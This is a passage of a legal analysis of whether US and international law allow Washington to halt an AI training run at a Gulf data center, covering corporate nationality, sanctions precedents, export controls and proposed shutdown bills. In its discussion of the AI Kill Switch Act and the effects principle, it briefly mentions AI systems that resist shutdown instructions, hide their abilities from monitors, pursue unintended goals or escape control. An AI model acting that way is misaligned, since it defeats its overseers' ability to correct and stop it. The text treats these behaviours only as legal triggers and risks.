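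### Whose national is a subsidiary?

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's Barcelona Traction judgment (1970). Barcelona Traction was incorporated in Canada and supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who, it said, owned most of the shares. The International Court held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. The alleged wrong was to the company, so only Canada, the company's national state, could complain.

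The judges wrote that the traditional rule assigns a company to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. They acknowledged that some governments also consider where its managers are based or who owns its shares, but found that no such test had gained general acceptance.

Under this rule the Gulf subsidiary is Emirati. Its chips, staff and electricity contract are all in the Gulf, so it has closer practical ties to the host state than Barcelona Traction had to Canada, where that company kept its office, accounts and share registers but ran no power stations.

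American lawyers can reply that the judges discussed nationality only in relation to diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring claims for its nationals. They did not decide whether a state may regulate a foreign company that its nationals own. They also accepted that courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", treating a company and its owners as one, to prevent fraud or the evasion of legal duties. This exception would help the United States if the Delaware company moved a halted run into a new subsidiary, but much less if the subsidiary had operated the site for years.

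Barcelona Traction could even help the United States if the host state interfered with the parent. The judges counted voting at general meetings among shareholders' own rights, so if the Emirates barred the Delaware company from voting to replace the subsidiary's board, the United States could bring a claim on behalf of its own national. If the Emirates instead took over the subsidiary's chips to finish the run, the injured company would be Emirati, and the United States would probably have no claim unless a treaty gave it one.

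In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, also adopted incorporation as the test for diplomatic protection. It made an exception for a company that is controlled by foreigners, does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and has its management and finances controlled from another country. A Cayman Islands company with no staff might fall under the exception, but a company incorporated in Abu Dhabi that runs a data center there would not.

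Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, call the American "control theory" an improper use of nationality as a basis for jurisdiction. They also say that European courts hearing contract disputes have refused to give effect to sanctions based on this theory, as a Paris court did in the 1965 Fruehauf case.

### What the American restatements allow

The Third Restatement, published in 1987, is closer to the foreign view than to the US government's. Under section 414, a state ordinarily may not regulate companies organized abroad on the ground that its nationals own or control them. FindLaw's *Current Issues Regarding Corporate Governance and Multinational Corporations* calls this the "entity" approach, in which each country applies its law to the companies incorporated there, and reports that most commentators prefer it.

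Section 414 has exceptions, though. A state may give a parent directions about its subsidiaries on matters such as consolidated accounts, disclosure to investors and tax returns. In exceptional cases it may go further and direct either the parent or the subsidiary. Whether it may do so depends on these factors, among others:

- how essential the rule is to a program that serves a major national interest;
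- whether the program can work only if it also covers foreign subsidiaries;
- whether the rule conflicts with the law or policy of the subsidiary's home state.

A halt order would do fairly well on the first two factors, because preventing a dangerous model is a major national interest and a ban that left out subsidiaries would be easy to avoid. The order would do badly on the third if the host state wanted the run to continue. Section 414 also makes an order to the subsidiary harder to justify than one to the parent, which gives a president a legal reason to address the Delaware parent in addition to the practical ones.

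Section 414 did not settle the question even within the United States, since Congress passed the Cuban Democracy Act five years later. The Fourth Restatement, of 2018, has no equivalent section. It also drops the Third's rule that international law requires a state to weigh the interests involved each time it regulates conduct abroad. Dodge reports that the drafters found too little support for that rule in state practice. They kept reasonableness as a principle that American courts may use to interpret statutes. Dodge (2021) later insisted that the new edition had not abandoned reasonableness as a rule of international law, although its genuine-connection test differs from the old weighing of interests.

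After this change, the host state can no longer cite the latest Restatement to argue that its interests must be weighed in every case. The US government loses the exception for major national programs but gains a looser test. The Restatement describes the listed grounds as the most common ones, so government lawyers could argue that ownership combined with other facts is a genuine connection. They might point out that engineers in California designed the model, the parent directs the run, and the results will go back to the United States. This seems a better argument than ownership alone, though other governments have given little sign of accepting it.

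### Europe and the Siberian pipeline

The fullest official objection to the American view dates from 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, or that used American technology under license. The main target was a pipeline meant to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In a message to Congress on August 24, Reagan said the aim was to "advance reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library, 1982).

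The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the new rules "unlawful under international law". Citing the Barcelona Traction case, the Communities accused Washington of seeking "to impose its corporate nationality" on companies that were mostly incorporated elsewhere. They conceded that the case was about diplomatic protection but thought it reflected a general principle. They wrote that the rules pressed European companies into carrying out American trade policy in Europe, which was "an unacceptable interference in the affairs of the European Community".

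Several of their other objections would fit a halt order at a Gulf data center:

- "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", so American-made equipment doesn't bring American jurisdiction with it. An Emirati lawyer could make the same argument about Nvidia chips.
- A company can't waive its government's rights by agreeing in a contract to follow American rules.
- The rules disrupted existing contracts without compensation, although earlier American embargoes had let companies finish some of theirs.
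- The United States had its own law against American companies joining foreign boycotts, so it was doing to others what it would not accept from them.

The third objection would be especially awkward for a halt order, because stopping a run already under way means interrupting existing contracts. But the Community's legal case was strongest because Reagan had relied on the foreign policy section of the export law rather than its national security section, and a president who halted a training run would certainly cite national security.

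The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, shipped compressors for the pipeline after the French government ordered it to, and the Commerce Department cut the subsidiary off from American exports. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He presented the decision as the result of an agreement with the allies on trade policy, but Ruys and Ryngaert attribute it to the uproar.

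### Cuba and the protests of 1992

The United States had already backed down over foreign subsidiaries' trade with Cuba. In the 1970s it let a Canadian subsidiary of an American car company trade with Cuba after Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau intervened, and it made a similar exception when Argentina threatened to nationalize an American-owned company. From 1975 it licensed most such trade if the host country allowed it. Herd (1994) reports in *The Cuban Democracy Act*, a critical law review note, that the government granted foreign subsidiaries more than 1,236 licenses from 1982 to 1989 and refused only 43.

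In October 1992, Congress passed the Cuban Democracy Act, which prohibited the licenses except for contracts that companies had already signed. The act's supporters wanted to cut off Fidel Castro's income after the collapse of the Soviet Union, his main trading partner. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies had traded $718 million worth of goods with Cuba in 1991, which according to Herd amounted to 18 percent of Cuba's hard-currency purchases.

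Other governments objected before President George H. W. Bush signed the bill. The European Community told Washington it could not accept the United States deciding alone how Europe traded with other countries. British ministers said Britain's trade policy toward Cuba was a matter for the British government, not Congress. Canada and Britain issued orders forbidding companies in their countries to comply. In November the UN General Assembly called on states not to apply laws whose effects abroad infringed other states' sovereignty. The vote was 59 to 3 with 71 abstentions, so it is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus.

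Herd concluded that the act could not be justified under international law and would harm American trade and diplomacy. Congress kept it anyway, and the protests did not prevent a similar rule for Iran twenty years later.

### What Washington can say in reply

The government's most practical reply is that companies can easily evade an embargo that leaves out foreign subsidiaries. Ruys and Ryngaert call the underlying problem "backfilling", in which companies outside the embargo replace those inside it, as a subsidiary would if it finished its parent's halted training run.

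American lawyers can also cite decades of practice, since the United States applied sanctions to foreign subsidiaries in 1963, 1979, 1988 and 2012. Practice can create customary law, but normally only if other states accept it, and the most affected states have repeatedly protested. The United States has also weakened its case by exempting subsidiaries from most sanctions.

Europe's own sanctions rules give Washington a better argument. Since June 2024 the European Union has required its companies to use their "best efforts" to keep the foreign entities they own or control from undermining its sanctions on Russia, so Washington could ask why Europe objects to American rules about foreign subsidiaries. But the European duty applies to the parent, much like the US Treasury's outbound investment rule, and the subsidiary itself doesn't have to obey European law. An order to the Delaware company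 to use its powers as an owner would therefore be easier to defend than an order to its foreign subsidiary.

The United States could also refuse to do business with the subsidiary instead of commanding it. Ruys and Ryngaert argue that penalties on foreign companies usually need a stronger connection to the United States than American sanctions have, but that limits on access to American banks and markets are lawful in principle, because no state has to let foreigners use its economy. If they are right, the United States could not fine the Gulf subsidiary for continuing to train but could stop American companies from trading with it.

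In 1982 the European Community was less willing to accept this distinction. It complained that Washington was using the loss of export privileges to force European companies to follow American law. Host states can also retaliate. China announced countermeasures against American secondary sanctions in 2026, according to the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA (2026).

### A run said to threaten the United States

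The protective and effects principles don't depend on who owns the subsidiary, so in theory they could also cover a training run conducted by the joint company or the landlord. Both principles are open to serious objections.

According to the Community's summary of an earlier Restatement, the protective principle means a state may punish acts abroad that threaten its security or the operation of its government, if developed legal systems generally treat such acts as crimes. The usual examples are spying, counterfeiting the state's currency and forging its official documents. Training a large AI model is not a crime in the Emirates or in the United States.

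Government lawyers would say the protective principle exists to let states defend themselves, and that a model able to attack power grids is more dangerous than forged passports. They could strengthen the claim by limiting the order to training runs for models whose earlier versions had shown dangerous abilities in tests. But under the Fourth Restatement, the conduct must be "directed against" the state's security. A company training a commercial product isn't directing anything against the United States, however reckless it may be. The principle would fit much better if the host government meant to use the model to attack American networks.

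The host state could also question whether the threat was the real reason for the order. If the United States let similar runs continue in Texas, the order would look like industrial policy, and the host could quote senators who have asked for rules to keep AI training in the United States for the sake of jobs. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine accepted that states may judge their own security interests but required them to do so in good faith. A host state would probably cite that ruling, although it concerned a trade treaty and not jurisdiction.

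The effects principle requires a substantial effect inside the regulating state. Some governments have accepted it reluctantly, and the European Community said in 1982 that it had "found less than general acceptance". A training run in Abu Dhabi has hardly any effect in the United States during the run. Any damage would come later, after someone released, stole or misused the model, or it acted by itself. The host state would argue that the United States can regulate those later acts, for example by banning the model from the American market.

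The United States could answer that waiting for the effect makes no sense if the harm might be irreversible. The Third Restatement covered conduct "intended to have" a substantial effect, so actual damage was not always necessary. But the company intends to sell a product, not to cause a disaster. No international court seems to have ruled on whether a small chance of enormous harm counts as a substantial effect. If officials had strong evidence that the training run would produce a model likely to escape control, I think the effects argument would be more convincing than the protective principle, because it depends on the size of the danger rather than on anyone's hostility.

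The Emirates, as host, could add that the United States should have come to them first. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If the training run was that dangerous, the United States could invoke this duty and ask the Emirates to stop the run.

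### Why American agents can't shut down the site

American officials need the host state's consent to carry out an order at the site, even if the order is valid. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, stated this limit on enforcement in the Lotus case of 1927, and section 432 of the Fourth Restatement repeats it. The limit applies even at the branch site, where the American company owns every machine.

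An American judge who orders the Delaware company to cancel the training run from California is probably not enforcing anything abroad. Dodge notes that no foreign government that filed a brief in the Microsoft Ireland case, including Ireland, described the warrant for emails in Dublin as enforcement on foreign soil, and that states have not protested such orders as one would expect if they considered them enforcement abroad. This is good evidence about orders to produce documents, but weaker evidence about orders to stop a training run. Having American agents break into the cluster remotely and disable it would be even harder to defend, because they would be acting directly on machines in the host state.

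The host's consent would largely remove these problems. Emirati police could close the site under Emirati law, and American technicians could help them. The United States would then have little need for its own order against the subsidiary.

### Why a breach wouldn't void the order at home

The company could not defeat the order in an American court simply by proving that it broke international law. In The Paquete Habana (1900), the Supreme Court ordered compensation for Cuban fishing boats that the US Navy had seized in wartime, because customary international law protected them. But the Court said that judges turn to custom where there is no treaty and no "controlling executive or legislative act". A statute that clearly covers foreign subsidiaries is such an act. In 1986 a federal appeals court also treated the attorney general's decision to keep Cuban refugees in detention as a controlling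 act, although scholars have disputed how far the executive's power to override custom extends.

International law is more useful to the company for interpreting a statute. Under the Charming Betsy canon, the company could argue that IEEPA's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" means only the jurisdiction international law allows. That argument could succeed because IEEPA doesn't name foreign subsidiaries.

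An unlawful arrest abroad would not necessarily stop a trial either. In 1990 people working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration kidnapped Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture an American agent, and flew him to Texas. Mexico protested. The Supreme Court accepted in 1992 that the kidnapping might have violated international law but held, 6–3, that he could still be tried. The same precedent would apply to an engineer whom American agents seized in Abu Dhabi.

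The host state could pursue the breach itself, but it would have trouble finding a court to hear the case. The United States stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction in 1986, so the Emirates could sue there only if a treaty allowed it or Washington agreed. They would more likely respond with measures of their own, such as restricting American companies' licenses or taking over the data center.

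## Which other powers, existing or proposed, could reach the site?

Of the other existing powers, export control law has the best chance of affecting a training run abroad. It applies to American technology wherever it goes, so it can bind even the foreign landlord at a leased site. But it mostly governs who may receive chips and code, and the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have used it to stop an American company from training its own model abroad. Several bills in Congress would let officials shut down or restrict dangerous AI systems, but the best known would not expressly give them power over training or foreign facilities.

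| Power | Trigger | What officials could order | Territorial hook | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act | A war declared by Congress | Forbid dealings in foreign property, or take the property | People and property subject to US jurisdiction | In force, but closed to new programs in peacetime |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Close or take over communications facilities | Facilities within US jurisdiction | In force |
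| Export Control Reform Act | None | Require or refuse licenses for controlled items | The item's American origin or technology | Permanent law |
| June executive order | A planned model release | Nothing; the process is voluntary | None | In force, framework unpublished |
| White House accord | None | Nothing | The companies' own promises | Signed in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious AI incident | Stop or shut down an AI system | None for shutdown orders | In a House committee |

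### Two wartime laws

In a declared war, the Trading with the Enemy Act would give a president all his IEEPA powers and more. He wouldn't need to find a threat from abroad, and he could take foreign property as well as freeze it. The act covers the property of any foreign country or national, so in a war with one country he could forbid the Delaware company to deal with a landlord from another. The Treasury's long practice of applying the act to foreign subsidiaries would also support him.

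The Trading with the Enemy Act counts a war as beginning when Congress declares it, which Congress last did in 1942. Fighting that Congress has only funded or authorized, as in Iran, doesn't qualify. Even in a declared war, the president could take only property subject to US jurisdiction, which an Emirati company's chips in Abu Dhabi normally wouldn't be. The act also exempts informational materials, as IEEPA does.

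Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is easier to trigger. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close any "facility or station for wire communication" within US jurisdiction, or take it over and compensate the owner. A proclaimed national emergency is enough for radio. Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt used the radio power to let the military close or take over stations, and Congress added the power over wires the following month.

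A data center in the Gulf is outside US jurisdiction, and a cluster doing calculations is hardly a communications facility. The president could more plausibly close the cable stations that connect California to the Gulf. That would cut off the engineers in California until they found another route, but it would also cut off everyone else who uses the cables, and the team at the data center could continue the training run without the engineers.

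### How export controls follow a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 doesn't require an emergency and, unlike the DPA's main powers, doesn't expire. It lets the Commerce Department control exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. A separate clause covers Americans' activities abroad, and Commerce has used it to restrict their work for Chinese chip factories.

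Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them. Commerce controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as American. Teter, in *Out of Control*, a law review comment, traces the rule to 1959, when it targeted military products, and breaks it down into conditions on the product, the inputs and the destination. Suppose a California company designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it, and another Taiwanese firm builds it into a server for a data center in Abu Dhabi. The rule works like this:

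1. **Product.** The chip has to be on the Commerce Department's control list. The version of the rule for advanced computing covers chips above certain levels of processing performance, and a chip for training large models easily qualifies.
2. **Inputs.** Either the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a factory with a major component that is such a product. Testing equipment can count as a major component. Advanced factories depend on American machines and software, so the chip meets this condition too.
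3. **Destination.** Some versions of the rule apply only to certain countries or buyers. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide.
4. **Result.** The chip is now "subject to" the export regulations, as if it had come from Texas. The Taiwanese seller must get whatever license the regulations require for Abu Dhabi.
5. **Afterwards.** The chip stays subject to the regulations inside the server. If the data center's owner later sells it to a company in another country, that sale may need a license too.

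Teter argues that the rule has become too broad, but she mainly objects to a version that restricts sales of almost anything, including old laptops, to listed companies. She considers rules limited to dangerous products much easier to justify. She also points out that the 2018 act covers only "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and directs the government to limit unilateral controls. A company could cite both points against a halt order that relied on chips, though courts would probably see an advanced AI chip as a legitimate concern.

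### Does the rule govern use, or only transfer?

The foreign direct product rule determines which items the regulations cover, and the regulations mainly control exports, reexports and transfers rather than computing. If the Delaware company's chips reached Abu Dhabi lawfully, training a new model on them is normally not an export or transfer.

The regulations can still affect use in two ways. First, nobody may knowingly use an illegally exported item. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break this rule, because it suspected that Huawei had obtained them in violation of US export controls. The rule doesn't apply to chips that arrived lawfully.

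The second way is more promising for a halt order. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, even if the item stays where it is. BIS could make training above a certain size a restricted end use. A data center that switched from running finished models to training a new one would then need a license, which BIS could refuse. Officials could also attach conditions when they first license the chips, and revoke the license for installed chips if the company broke those conditions.

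A company would have a good answer if it had used the chips for training from the start, since a second training run on the same machines doesn't change their use. It could also argue that Congress meant the act to keep technology from dangerous recipients, and that an American company's own branch isn't one. But a court challenge would be harder than one against most agency actions, because Congress exempted the act from most of the usual rules on judicial review. Teter thinks companies could still claim that BIS had exceeded its authority under the act, but she doesn't expect them to win often.

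The rule applies to the chip, so this approach would work the same way at all four sites, including the leased one. The landlord may have no American assets to seize, but it will probably want more American chips, and BIS can stop it from getting them.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS has started to regulate what foreign data centers do with their chips. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to the law firm Katten's note *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

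The rule requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know that the site gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or only about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) highlights two features that a halt order could copy:

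- The rule can apply to chips already installed. If a data center later starts providing the restricted service, its owner or operator needs authorization.
- Data centers that were already providing the service had 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop.

The 90-day provision is the closest thing in current export law to an order to stop using computers abroad. It may also be the easier of the two to challenge, because a data center that keeps operating as before has neither moved its chips nor changed their use.

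The rule does not restrict American companies that train their own models abroad. The Delaware company would need a license under the data center provision only if it, or its joint company in the Gulf, sold enough computing to Chinese customers or trained models for them.

The rule's effects also vary by country. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American company's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive chips without a license, so BIS can't impose conditions through one. But the exemption requires monthly reports on the parties involved and the chips' destination, quantity and performance, so officials would have a fairly good idea of where large training runs were possible.

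Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new license requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved companies. The other law firms' summaries don't list it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries already needed licenses before November, and the Emirates had been among them since 2023. Either way, BIS has more influence over an American site in Abu Dhabi than over one in Malaysia.

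BIS also formally abolished the January 2025 control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including those that companies produced abroad on controlled chips. BIS would normally have refused licenses to send the weights anywhere except the United States and 18 mostly allied countries. The rule let companies train models in the Gulf, but it would have restricted where they could send the finished weights.

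### Export controls on the model itself

The government could also control the code and weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce's June letter to Anthropic cited a power in the 2018 act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. A second letter, on June 26, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5.

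BIS's practice supports Rozenshtein's doubt about treating remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not count remote access to cloud software as an export, and that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

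A similar letter about the Gulf run would avoid that problem, because sending code or weights from California to Abu Dhabi is an export in the ordinary sense. BIS could forbid the Delaware company from sending them without a license. That could prevent a run from moving abroad but would do little to stop a run already under way with its code and data on site.

### Voluntary commitments

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for developers to submit frontier models to the government before release. Mayer Brown describes the process as voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The administration still hadn't published the framework on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,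 called the process a "de facto" licensing system and noted that its coverage of models was unclear.

The label is fair insofar as companies find it hard to refuse, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests. But the order doesn't compel anyone, so it needs no statutory power over companies, and it covers the release of models, not their training. Officials could use the same informal pressure against a training run in the Gulf, because no territorial limit would apply to a request.

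The White House accord that six company heads signed with Trump in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it contains no claim of legal power to compel them. If a company publicly promised to follow the accord at all its sites and then ignored it at a site in the Gulf, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the promise as deceptive. That case would be about misleading the public, and it would probably come long after the training run had finished.

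### The shutdown bill

The best-known proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security order shutdowns after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

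The company would then have to take action "proportionate" to the incident. The bill lists stopping a model from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days, a much stronger deterrent than the $50,000 a day in Marc Rich. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. The company would also have to preserve the weights, so it could resume if it won.

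The bill would be a poor tool against the Gulf run for three reasons.

**The bill covers models already in use.** Training isn't on the list of things the secretary can stop, though the list isn't exhaustive. A company is covered only if it offers the technology to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new model that nobody outside the company has used would probably not qualify. Broadband Breakfast similarly questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach in July, which led up to the bill. The breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began inside a structured test, and the bill excludes such tests. The department could update the definitions by rule each year, which might let it include developers of unreleased models.

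The power to order shutdowns doesn't apply abroad. The only clause that mentions activity abroad lets the department investigate "outside the United States", consistent with applicable law. Courts look at each provision separately, so this clause wouldn't extend the power to issue orders. A company would cite it as evidence that Congress knew how to mention foreign countries and left them out of the shutdown power. An annual rule from the department couldn't extend that power abroad, because courts expect a clear statement from Congress, which an agency can't supply.

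The bill doesn't bind a subsidiary merely because its parent is covered. The bill defines affiliates, but uses the term only to add up revenue. A Gulf subsidiary would have to meet the definition of a covered company itself, and even then the presumption against extraterritoriality would protect it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise he will have to introduce it again. He will have more influence in the new Congress because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

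### Other bills

The FRONTIER Act would suit a halt order better because it covers development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary wouldn't have to wait for an incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. They disagree with Lieu mainly over how far it should override state AI laws.

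Two Senate proposals rely on access to the American market. Senator John Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass it quickly on September 16 (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

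A rule about US sales has a domestic focus, so it can apply to a model trained anywhere. It would make finishing a training run in the Gulf less profitable, but a developer could still finish the run if it had enough customers elsewhere or mainly wanted the model for its own use.

### Words that would cover the site

Congress could extend the shutdown bill to the Gulf with a few sentences. The phrase about location in the first sentence below follows the CLOUD Act:

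> The Secretary may order a covered entity to stop training a covered technology, whether the training takes place within or outside the United States. The order also binds any entity, wherever organized, that the covered entity owns or controls. No person may use an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations to continue the training.

The first sentence would cover the branch site and the tenant at a leased site. The second would add the subsidiary site, and the third would add the joint company and the landlord on the basis of their chips. Each sentence would extend American authority further than the one before. American courts would probably enforce all three, but other governments would object most to the third, as Europe did in the pipeline dispute.

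The drafters would also have to expand the bill's definitions of "covered technology" to include a model still in training and "covered entity" to include a developer that hadn't released its model. They should also name a court for violations committed entirely abroad, since the lack of one counted against the government in Aramco.

The drafters of a halt statute would have to decide whether to excuse companies when the host country's law forbids them to stop. When Congress extended Title VII to Americans working abroad, it excused employers from complying where that would break the law of the country where the workplace is. If a halt statute had the same exception, the Emirates could protect the run by making it illegal to shut down the cluster. Without the exception, the Delaware company could face US penalties for continuing the run or Emirati penalties for stopping it.
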